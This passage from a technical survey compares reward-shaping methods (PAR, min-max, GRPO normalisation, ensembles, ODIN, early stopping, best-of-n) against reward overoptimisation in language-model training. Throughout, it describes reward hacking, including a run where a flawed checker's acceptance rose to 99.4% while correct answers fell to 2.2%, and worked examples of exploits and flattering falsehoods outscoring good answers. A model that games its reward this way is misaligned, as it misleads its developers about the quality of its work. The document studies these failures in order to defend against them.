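Min-max rescales scores linearly so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. It doesn't flatten at the top, yet it came within four points of PAR, so saturation can't be the whole explanation over one epoch. Dividing every score by the range also makes the KL penalty stronger relative to the reward. If scores span 20 points, min-max with beta at 0.005 has the same optimum as the raw score with beta at 0.1. An unshaped run with that stronger penalty would show how much of the benefit comes from the penalty alone.

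The log-sigmoid ended slightly below the base model, although Wang, Nagpal and colleagues had found it better than raw rewards at every level of KL divergence. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the table compares models after equal amounts of training rather than at equal KL divergence. The log-sigmoid also has no lower bound, so a very bad response can still produce a very large negative reward.

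### Longer training and other models

Fu and colleagues trained the strongest methods for a second epoch. Min-max and a method that averages several reward models both declined, while PAR kept a high win rate throughout. This is better evidence for saturation than the first epoch's results, because min-max had performed about as well as PAR until then.

PAR doesn't always prevent reward hacking, though. With Llama3-8B on Anthropic's helpfulness data, its win rate stayed above 60% from step 10,000 to step 30,000, but signs of hacking then appeared. The researchers suspect the cause is how fast the sigmoid approaches its upper limit.

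PAR's reward is a predicted win rate, so it is easy to check. An average reward of 0.7 should go with a win rate of about 70%. Fu and colleagues find that this calibration breaks down near 0.8. For a single response and reference, a reward of 0.8 corresponds to a centred score of only 1.4, where the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope. PAR therefore continues to reward higher scores well beyond the point where the reward model stops being reliable.

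The win rates should be read with some caution because they depend mainly on a language model's judgement. The researchers included only a small human check.

The paper also compares PAR with unshaped rewards across four base models and four training algorithms. It concludes that PAR is most useful for actor-critic methods, such as PPO, when the critic's predictions become unstable. PAR made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic. A Llama model's win rate fell from 0.68 to 0.52 when trained on unshaped rewards, while the PAR version ended at 0.62. With Qwen3, the unshaped reward did slightly better.

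The Llama result matters because steadying a critic can't explain it. But PAR's final 0.62 is below the 0.68 that the unshaped run reached earlier, so here too PAR slowed a decline without producing a better model than early stopping would have.

### The drift bound is empty at this beta

The KL divergence can be at most B/beta. PAR's rewards are at most 1 and Fu and colleagues set beta to 0.005, so the limit is 200. The density ratio could then be as high as e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷. Best-of-60,000 sampling has a divergence of only 10, so a limit of 200 rules out nothing a developer would worry about.

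In version 1 of the running example, the optimal policy for the sigmoid at this beta is still more than 100 million times more likely to produce the exploit than the excellent answer. If Gemma2-2B had faced such an exploit and trained to the optimum, PAR would not have stopped it from favouring the exploit.

Real training stops far short of that optimum. What matters over one or two epochs is how strongly each update favours higher scores, and here saturation does have an effect. At a given centred score, PAR with beta at 0.005 gives the same local trade-off between score and divergence as raw rewards with these much larger values of beta:

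| Centred score | Equivalent beta for raw rewards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 15 |

The model thus has a strong incentive to overtake the base model and very little incentive to go from a centred score of 6 to 8. In the Gemma2-2B experiments, the unshaped, standardised, clipped and log-sigmoid runs began to show reward hacking when their raw proxy reward reached a threshold of about 6. Min-max and PAR stayed below that threshold during the first epoch. The threshold is in raw scores, so it can't be read directly off the table, but a weaker incentive at high scores would explain why PAR took longer to reach the threshold.

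PAR changes the goal, but only by making high scores less valuable relative to the KL penalty, and it gives the model no information about which high scores are genuine.

### How large rewards destabilise a critic

PPO updates the model using each response's advantage, which is roughly how much the reward exceeded the critic's prediction. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The critic learns by reducing the squared error of its predictions, so larger errors cause larger corrections.

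Suppose nine responses score 2 and one exploit scores 20. A critic that can't tell them apart in advance will predict the average, 3.8. A good answer that scores 3 then has an advantage of −0.8, so training makes it less likely even though it is better than almost everything else the model produces. With PAR and a reference that scores 2, the nine responses each get a reward of 0.5 and the exploit gets almost 1, so the average is 0.55. The good answer gets 0.73, so its advantage is +0.18.

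If the response that scored 20 were a brilliant answer instead of an exploit, it would disrupt learning about the good answer in the same way. A bounded reward can therefore be useful even when the proxy ranks every response correctly.

Large rewards can also make the critic's other predictions worse. The critic uses the same parameters to predict the reward for every response, and before any limit on update size is applied, an error of 18 changes those parameters 18 times as much as an error of 1. The average score also rises during training, so a critic trained on unshaped rewards has to keep adjusting to higher targets. PAR keeps the target between 0 and 1, apart from the KL penalties.

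Fu and colleagues' version of PPO rescales advantages within each batch, which evens out the updates to the language model. The critic doesn't benefit, because it still learns from rewards in their original units.

The paper supports this account with a theorem on variance, but its bound is too loose to be informative. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in the experiments, the bound is a million. A reward of 1 at every step would give the same figure, since 1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + ... = 1,000, and 1,000² is a million. A simpler argument gives a far tighter limit. PAR gives its reward only once, at the end of the response, so its contribution to the total lies between 0 and 1 and has a variance of at most 0.25.

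PAR also reduces variance. The sigmoid's slope is never above 1/4, so for a fixed reference the reshaped score has at most a sixteenth of the raw score's variance. Dividing every score by 4 would also cut the variance to a sixteenth, without any bound or saturation. But division can't stop one extreme score from outweighing all the others, as a bound can.

Two of Fu and colleagues' results suggest that a steadier critic is only part of the explanation. First, standardising rewards with a running mean keeps their average near 0 and their spread near 1, which should give the critic an easy target, yet that run collapsed completely. Second, several failed runs earned rising proxy rewards while their win rates fell. If a broken critic had been the only problem, their proxy rewards should have fallen too. An unstable critic may have initially pushed the model towards strange text, but the reward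 model gave that text high scores.

With GRPO on Gemma2-2B, by contrast, the win rate and the proxy reward declined together late in training, so this was a training failure rather than overoptimisation. PAR did slightly better than the unshaped reward before the decline but didn't prevent it.

### Group normalisation restores a saturated signal

Much current training has no critic to steady. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the field, find that critic-free methods dominate current practice. GRPO, the best known of them, draws a group of responses to each prompt and uses the group itself for comparison:

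advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. Fu and colleagues note that min-max scaling and the raw score are therefore equivalent under GRPO. PAR does have an effect because its sigmoid is nonlinear, but GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation removes much of that effect.

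Take five responses with centred scores from 4 to 8. All of them are on the flat part of the sigmoid, where the reward should barely distinguish them:

| Centred score | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR reward | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.9991 | 0.9997 |
| Advantage with PAR | −1.9 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Advantage with raw scores | −1.4 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The PAR rewards differ by less than 0.018, but dividing them by their standard deviation of 0.0065 magnifies every gap about 150 times, so the group influences the model as strongly as any other.

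Moving all the scores further up the curve barely changes the advantages. Far above its midpoint, the sigmoid of a score z is very close to 1 − exp(−z), so raising every score by the same amount shrinks the gaps between rewards by nearly the same factor. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels that factor. Centred scores from 10 to 14 therefore give nearly the same advantages as scores from 4 to 8. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant is one in a million, the advantages only start to shrink noticeably when the lowest score in the group is around 13.

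GRPO also applies its KL penalty separately from the advantages. In Fu and colleagues' PPO, the KL penalty is part of the reward, so shrinking the rest of the reward gives the penalty more relative weight. In GRPO, the division restores the reward's full size and leaves the penalty unchanged, so the much larger equivalent betas in the earlier table don't apply to GRPO.

Some of the curve's shape does survive. Suppose a group in version 1 of the running example contains a poor answer, two good answers, an excellent answer and the exploit, and PAR's reference scores 0:

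| Response | Raw scores | PAR | Capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor answer | −0.95 | −1.60 | −1.60 |
| Good answers | −0.48 | −0.22 | −0.27 |
| Excellent answer | 0 | 0.67 | 1.07 |
| Exploit | 1.91 | 1.37 | 1.07 |

With raw scores, the exploit raises the average so much that the excellent answer isn't reinforced. PAR gives the excellent answer a clear positive advantage, although the exploit's is still twice as large. This could be why PAR slowed the decline of the Llama model under GRPO. But once most responses in a group are exploits, the curve only affects how the credit is divided among them.

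### What GRPO already bounds

GRPO limits the training signal even when the reward itself has no limit. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) shows that in a group of K responses, an advantage can't fall below −(K − 1)/√K, however extreme the reward. By symmetry, it can't rise above (K − 1)/√K, which is about 2.5 for eight responses. An exploit that scores a million therefore can't overwhelm an update as it could with PPO. These limits apply when the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by K − 1. The tables above divide by K, as Fu and colleagues do, which gives a limit of √(K − 1), or 2 for five responses.

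This protection also weakens legitimate penalties. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* considers a developer who can check only a few responses with a more reliable test. To make up for the cheats that go unchecked, the developer enlarges the penalty for each one found. GRPO shrinks the enlarged penalty back to its limit and gives every other response in the group, including undetected cheats, a positive advantage. In a group of four cheats and four honest failures, the average push on the cheats was +0.468 without checks and −0.468 when the developer checked every response. With a few checks and enlarged penalties, it was +0.016, which does not deter cheating.

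A small bounded reward can also become a large training signal. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. An agent earned 10 for completing a task and nothing for failing. It also gained a small reward at each step when its prediction of what it would see next became more accurate, and lost some when it became less accurate. These gains and losses cancelled along the way, so they could never change the total by more than 0.1, which would have little effect on an agent that maximized total reward.

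Yet every run that kept this extra reward under standard GRPO collapsed in ALFWorld. The agents settled into situations where nothing surprising happened, so their predictions became almost perfect while their success rate fell to about zero. The collapse came from groups in which every attempt failed and so earned 0 for the task. Most of the remaining differences in reward then came from the prediction rewards, and GRPO magnified them to full strength when it divided by the group's standard deviation. Reducing the prediction reward's weight from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 made no difference, because the division cancelled the weight. When Wang removed only this division, success returned to the level of agents trained without the extra reward.

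Completing the task still earned the highest total reward in this experiment, so the bounded bonus had hardly changed the goal. The training algorithm failed to optimise for that goal. Wang concludes that the safety Fu and colleagues associate with a bounded reward doesn't hold when group normalisation is applied to individual steps.

### Keeping or dropping the division

The simplest remedy is Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If each score is true quality plus random noise, dividing gives every group equal influence, even groups whose responses are equally good and whose scores differ only by noise. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), dropping the division when training with a learned reward model raised a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate from 48.7% to 52.6%. It made little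 difference on mathematics problems with pass-or-fail rewards.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports the same problem in image generation, where reward models often give similar images nearly identical scores. It calls the magnified score differences an "illusory advantage" and identifies them as a cause of reward hacking. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also criticises GRPO's normalisation for not accounting for how reliable the scores are.

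A saturating curve is designed to cluster scores tightly, which makes this problem more likely. The curve and the division work against each other, so a developer who wants groups of very high scores to have less influence needs to drop the division. Without it, PAR would work more as intended, and no advantage in the group of five with centred scores from 4 to 8 would exceed 0.013 in size.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that dividing by the standard deviation of rewards acts as an adaptive step size, with larger steps where rewards vary little and smaller ones where they vary a lot. Removing the division loses this adjustment for every prompt, including prompts where small differences in score are real.

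### Independent tests of shape in critic-free training

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *GEOALIGN*, included PAR among the baselines for a different method. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO and used another language model to score dialogue responses from 0 to 1:

| Task and model | Unshaped | PAR |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.835 | 0.849 |
| Dialogue, 4 billion parameters | 0.867 | 0.876 |
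| Mathematics, 1.7 billion parameters | 39.8 | 39.3 |
| Mathematics, 4 billion parameters | 54.8 | 55.0 |

The mathematics rewards were 0 or 1. Any increasing curve applied to two values only shifts and rescales them, so PAR should have had no effect under GRPO. The small differences in those two rows are probably variation between runs.

Saturation may have had little to do with PAR's apparent modest success in the dialogue results. The reward model's average score was only 0.051 before training and 0.084 after it, and the sigmoid is almost straight over differences that small. Even at a centred score of 0.1, it departs from a straight line by less than a tenth of a percent, and GRPO cancels the straight part. Unless Zhou and colleagues rescaled the scores before applying PAR, they were in effect comparing two nearly identical rewards.

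*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) offers another test of whether the size of a score matters, because it keeps only the ranking within each group. The top response gets an advantage of 2, the bottom one gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. Applying any strictly increasing curve to the rewards, including PAR, therefore has no effect on the result. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on summarisation and chat, using a learned reward model. GOPO earned higher rewards than GRPO throughout training, and a language-model judge preferred its responses at most stages.

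Part of that improvement may just reflect faster training. With eight responses per group, the mean squared advantage is 1.7 times as large in GOPO as in GRPO, which, according to the paper, also makes the model move away from its starting point more quickly. Still, the result suggests that a reward model's scores carry little useful information beyond their order, at least on these tasks. If so, flattening the scores can't recover much that the ranking has missed.

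The clearest test of whether bounding fixes the goal is to train on a bounded reward with an algorithm that has no critic to destabilise. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes training with one such algorithm, GRPO, on a flawed checker that only accepted or rejected each response, so no reward could be extreme. The normalisation also limited every advantage. Over 20 rounds of training, the share of test responses that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same pattern appeared in all five repetitions. The starting model already exploited the checker in 56% of its responses, so it didn't have to discover the exploit, and training raised that share to 98%.

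## Can other defences change what a reshaped reward cannot?

A fixed monotone curve uses only the proxy reward, which doesn't show when a higher-scoring response is worse. Other defences use an additional input, and the errors they can fix depend largely on what that input is.

| Defence | What it uses besides the proxy score | Can it reverse a mis-ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap, clip, logarithm or sigmoid | Nothing | No |
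| Repeated labelling | New human judgements | Yes |
| Ensemble | Scores from other reward models | Yes, where they disagree |
| Separating out length | The length of each response | Yes, if length caused it |
| Sparse factors | The original comparisons, plus an assumption that few features matter | Sometimes |
| Removing known exploits | Labelled examples of them | Yes, for similar exploits |
| Early stopping | A judge, or a limit on how wrong the proxy is | No |
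| Cautious selection | The base model's probabilities | No |

### Labelling the trained model's own outputs

In version 1 of the running example, the exploit makes up one in 1,000 of the base model's responses, so raters will hardly ever see it. After training on raw rewards with beta at 0.5, it makes up 952 in 1,000. If the developer then collects new comparisons, raters will have many opportunities to mark the exploit down before the developer retrains the reward model and trains the language model again.

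Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of RLHF, and the gains from retraining began to level off after the third. The most robust design restarted the language model from the base model in each round, which somewhat limited how far it could optimise. Their labels came from a gold model, so they were correct by definition.

Human raters are less reliable. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *ODIN* that repeated labelling is expensive and works only if the ratings are good and the raters' biases are under control. In version 2, raters who believe the flattering falsehood will approve it in every round.

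### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble replaces one reward model with several, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose three models score version 1's exploit at 6, 2.5 and 1, and all give the excellent answer 2. The exploit's average is 3.17, so averaging still ranks it first. Its lowest score is 1, so ranking by the lowest score puts the excellent answer first. But this method also lets one model's unfairly low score push a good response down the ranking.

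*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three rules for combining the reward models' scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n, the last two rules showed no overoptimisation, while the average did overoptimise when 25% of the training labels were wrong. With PPO, the same two rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it.

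Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

effective reward = −beta × log(average of exp(−r / beta))

The average is over the scores that the reward models give to one response. A large beta brings the result close to the plain average, and a small beta brings it close to the minimum. In the example above, the exploit's effective reward is 2.3 with beta at 2 and 1.5 with beta at 0.5, so the exploit's reward drops below the excellent answer's as the KL penalty weakens. This helps because exploits do the most harm when the penalty is weak. But if all the models give a response the same score, the formula returns that score unchanged.

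Shared errors are the main weakness of ensembles. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared ensembles whose reward models were pretrained separately with ensembles whose reward models shared one pretrained network and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), a review of this work, the separately pretrained ensembles held up better under optimisation, but all their members still shared some failures. The same review describes a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement between models was only weakly related to their errors, perhaps because the models all came from one language model.

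*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward where ensemble members disagree and also where human annotators do. The reduction for annotator disagreement could lower the reward for version 2's falsehood if some raters noticed it, even if every reward model gave it a high score.

Averaging the parameters of several reward models into one network is an alternative that takes less compute. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 method of this kind by Ramé and colleagues that made reward models more robust on unfamiliar text. But the merged network gives only one score, so it can't be used to find where the original models disagreed.

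### Taking length out of the score

ODIN changes the reward model itself to try to remove the incentive to write longer answers. The model has two outputs, whose sum must predict the raters' choices. An extra training term pushes one output to correlate with length and the other not to. The developer then discards the length output and trains the language model on the other.

ODIN can change rankings because it removes the part of the reward that comes from length. Suppose length accounted for 1 point of the flattering falsehood's 1.5. Without that point, the falsehood would score 0.5 and fall below the good answer, a reordering no monotone curve could achieve. If the point came from flattery instead, ODIN would not remove it.

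Chen and colleagues tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and about 22,000 human comparisons:

| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between score and length | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy, pairs where raters chose the longer response | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy, pairs where raters chose the shorter response | 39.3% | 45.4% |

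ODIN was the better reward model to optimise, although its test accuracy is slightly lower and it still gets more than half of the last group wrong. When GPT-4 compared the trained models with the base model, the best ones trained with ODIN did better than the best ones trained with the ordinary reward model at average response lengths of 210 tokens or more. Eight students who compared models with responses of similar length also preferred those trained with ODIN.

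The extra information comes from the developer, who has decided that length deserves no reward. But raters chose the longer response in 66% of the test pairs, and some of those responses were probably better because they said more. Forcing the correlation between length and reward to zero discards that part of the signal too.

### Sparse factors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to remove shortcuts that nobody has named in advance. Their reward model describes each response by about 1,000 non-negative factors and adds them up using the same weights for every response. Training favours keeping most factors and most weights close to zero. They hope that a preference for padding or neat formatting ends up in its own factor, which then gets almost no weight.

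On pairs in which the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.488 to 0.123. But the model became only slightly more likely to prefer the better response. Its accuracy on those pairs rose from 33.6% to 36.3%, so it still ranked nearly two-thirds of them wrongly.

Duan and colleagues also report that the shared weights correct a mis-ranking in 25.5% of test pairs. The comparison is with an unweighted version of the same model, so the figure isn't a count of errors that an ordinary reward model would have made. It is also hard to reconcile with the model's accuracy. The weights supposedly strengthened a correct ranking in another 64.9% of pairs, which would make about 90% correct in total, but the small model the team appears to have used scored only about 72% on that benchmark.

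The best-of-n results are more convincing. Duan and colleagues drew up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored the winners with a separate gold model. With Gemma-2-2B, the higher-scoring of their two small base models, the ordinary reward model's winners had the highest proxy scores and the lowest gold scores, while the sparse model's winners had the highest gold scores. The method also adds little training time, just over 1% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model. A three-model ensemble raised accuracy on familiar data from 68.8% to 69.9%, while the single sparse model reached 74.2%.

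Without any new labels, the sparse model got more information from the existing ones because it used the content of each response, whereas a reshaping curve uses only the final score. If the raters preferred wrong responses for a reason that recurs throughout the data, a sparse model would probably learn that preference too.

### Removing exploits that someone has already found

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with clipping. Its method repairs a model after training. It compares the trained model's responses with the base model's and learns a reward that would explain the difference. It then splits that reward into features and looks for those that contribute unusually heavily to known examples of reward hacking. Finally, it trains the model further with a penalty on those features.

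They tested it in a set-up with a gold reward model:

| Method | Gold reward | Proxy reward minus gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped proxy | 3.52 | 1.86 |
| Reward clipping | 3.72 | 1.48 |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 |
| InfoRM, a reward model trained to discard irrelevant features | 3.95 | 1.08 |
| IR³, penalising the suspect features | 4.38 | 0.41 |

Clipping raised the gold reward a little, and IR³ raised it about four times as much. But IR³ had roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the behaviour it was meant to remove, while clipping had none. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that relying on such examples limits IR³'s use against exploits nobody has anticipated.

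### When to stop training

Early stopping leaves the proxy's ranking of policies unchanged but limits how far training optimises the proxy. *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation of why this can work. In a task with finitely many states and actions, each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates give how often it takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through it.

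Training on the proxy moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees away, true value rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid, where some action's frequency has fallen to zero, and must then move along that face. The proxy still rises, but more slowly, and the new direction may lead away from the true reward. The direction changes again at each further face, and true value may start to fall at any of these turns.

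This leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the true direction is at most θ degrees from the proxy's, and the next step is φ degrees from the proxy's. The step can then be as much as θ + φ degrees from the true direction, so it can lower true value only if θ + φ is more than 90. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ, which is less than sin θ exactly when θ + φ is more than 90. The developer should therefore stop once the proxy is rising at less than sin θ times its greatest possible rate.

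Karwowski and colleagues tested an early-stopping rule on small grid worlds, trees and random environments. True value rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and in none with it. However, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

In version 2 of the running example, the loss comes from stopping early. With one prompt, a policy is four probabilities, and the angle between proxy and true value is 68 degrees. Training moves from the base model straight in the proxy's direction until the poor answer's probability reaches zero, where the average true value is 0.95. The next stretch would raise the proxy at only 48% of its original rate. The stopping rule requires 93%, so training stops. If it had continued, it would have ended at the excellent answer, with a true value of 2.

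The angle between the proxy and the true reward has to be estimated from information outside the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using the amount of training data or expert judgements of true value. If the estimate is too low, the stopping rule may give no protection. Developers of language models more often decide when to stop training by watching a trusted judge's scores, which also come from outside the proxy. PAR makes this easier by widening the range of stopping points that give a good model.

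### Why best-of-n gets worse with more draws

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how much true value best-of-n loses compared with some good policy. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the loss is at most

R × C / n + ε × √n

Here R is the range of the rewards, and ε² is the proxy's average squared error on the base model's responses. C measures how well the base model covers the good policy's responses. It is the average ratio of the good policy's density to the base model's, so if the good policy always gives version 1's excellent answer, C is 1/0.099, or about 10.

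The first term falls as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good response. The second term is the square-root growth mentioned earlier. It arises because best-of-n can make any response up to n times as likely as in the base model, including one that the proxy badly overrates. In version 1, ε² is 0.001 × 8² = 0.064, all from the exploit. With 1,000 draws, the second term is 8. The actual average error is about 5, because the exploit is selected 63% of the time and the proxy overrates it by 8.

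Huang and colleagues prove that even with a perfect choice of n, the loss can still be of order ε^(2/3), while better methods achieve order ε.

They also prove a limit for every method that only draws responses from the base model and uses their probabilities and proxy scores. Any such method loses at least a quarter of ε × √C in some cases. Reshaping the reward passes the proxy scores through a curve, which is another calculation on the same inputs, so the limit still applies. Only better information about true value can lower it.

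Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches this limit up to a constant. It approximately samples from the optimum under a chi-squared penalty. This optimum has the same form as the one for a Rényi limit of order 2, and both give no probability to responses that score below a threshold. The method sets the threshold from one batch of draws, then goes through a second batch and accepts each response with a probability that rises with its score. Extra draws make the sampling more accurate without increasing the pressure on the proxy.

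In version 1, with the chi-squared penalty's strength set to 0.1, the exploit's share stays near 5% and the average true value stays near 1.80, no matter how many responses the method draws. The exploit still has the highest density ratio of the four responses. The method limits the exploit's share because the exploit is rare in the base model. That rarity is a reason to distrust its score, but it doesn't prove that the exploit is a bad response.

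Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics problems with 8,192 draws from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. With a weak reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method by 12.4%. The comparison somewhat favours the cautious method, because they used the best penalty strength they found for it but kept n fixed at a very large value for best-of-n.

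### Adding a curve to the other defences

Reshaping takes only a line of code and needs no new labels, extra reward models or examples of exploits. It can also outperform a defence that requires several reward models. In Fu and colleagues' second epoch of training, performance declined under a reward averaged over several models but held up under PAR. A developer can also combine reshaping with better data.

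Tests of such combinations give mixed support. Chen and colleagues ran a large search over reward clips, KL penalties, length penalties and PPO's own clipping. A well-chosen reward clip improved results at lengths close to the base model's, but a tight clip at 1 held back learning. Changing the KL penalty made little difference once the reward clip was in place. Tightening PPO's own clipping gained about 2.5 points without the reward clip, but adding the reward clip made the best setting harder to find. The best combination still did worse than ODIN, which needed no reward clip to control length.

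A curve can do more in an ensemble if the developer applies it to each score before averaging, as with several candidate rewards. Capping the exploit's three scores of 6, 2.5 and 1 at 2 gives an average of 1.67, which puts the exploit below the excellent answer. Capping the average instead only ties the two answers. The cap can help reverse the ranking here because one of the three models already scored the exploit below the excellent answer.

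Combining a cap with early stopping can help or hurt. In version 1, the angle between proxy and true value is 133 degrees, so in Karwowski and colleagues' geometry even the first step lowers true value. A cap at 1 reduces the angle to 84 degrees, so some training is safe. In version 2, a cap at 1.5 increases the angle from 68 to 79 degrees, so a correct stopping rule would have to be stricter. A developer can't tell which case applies without some estimate of true value.
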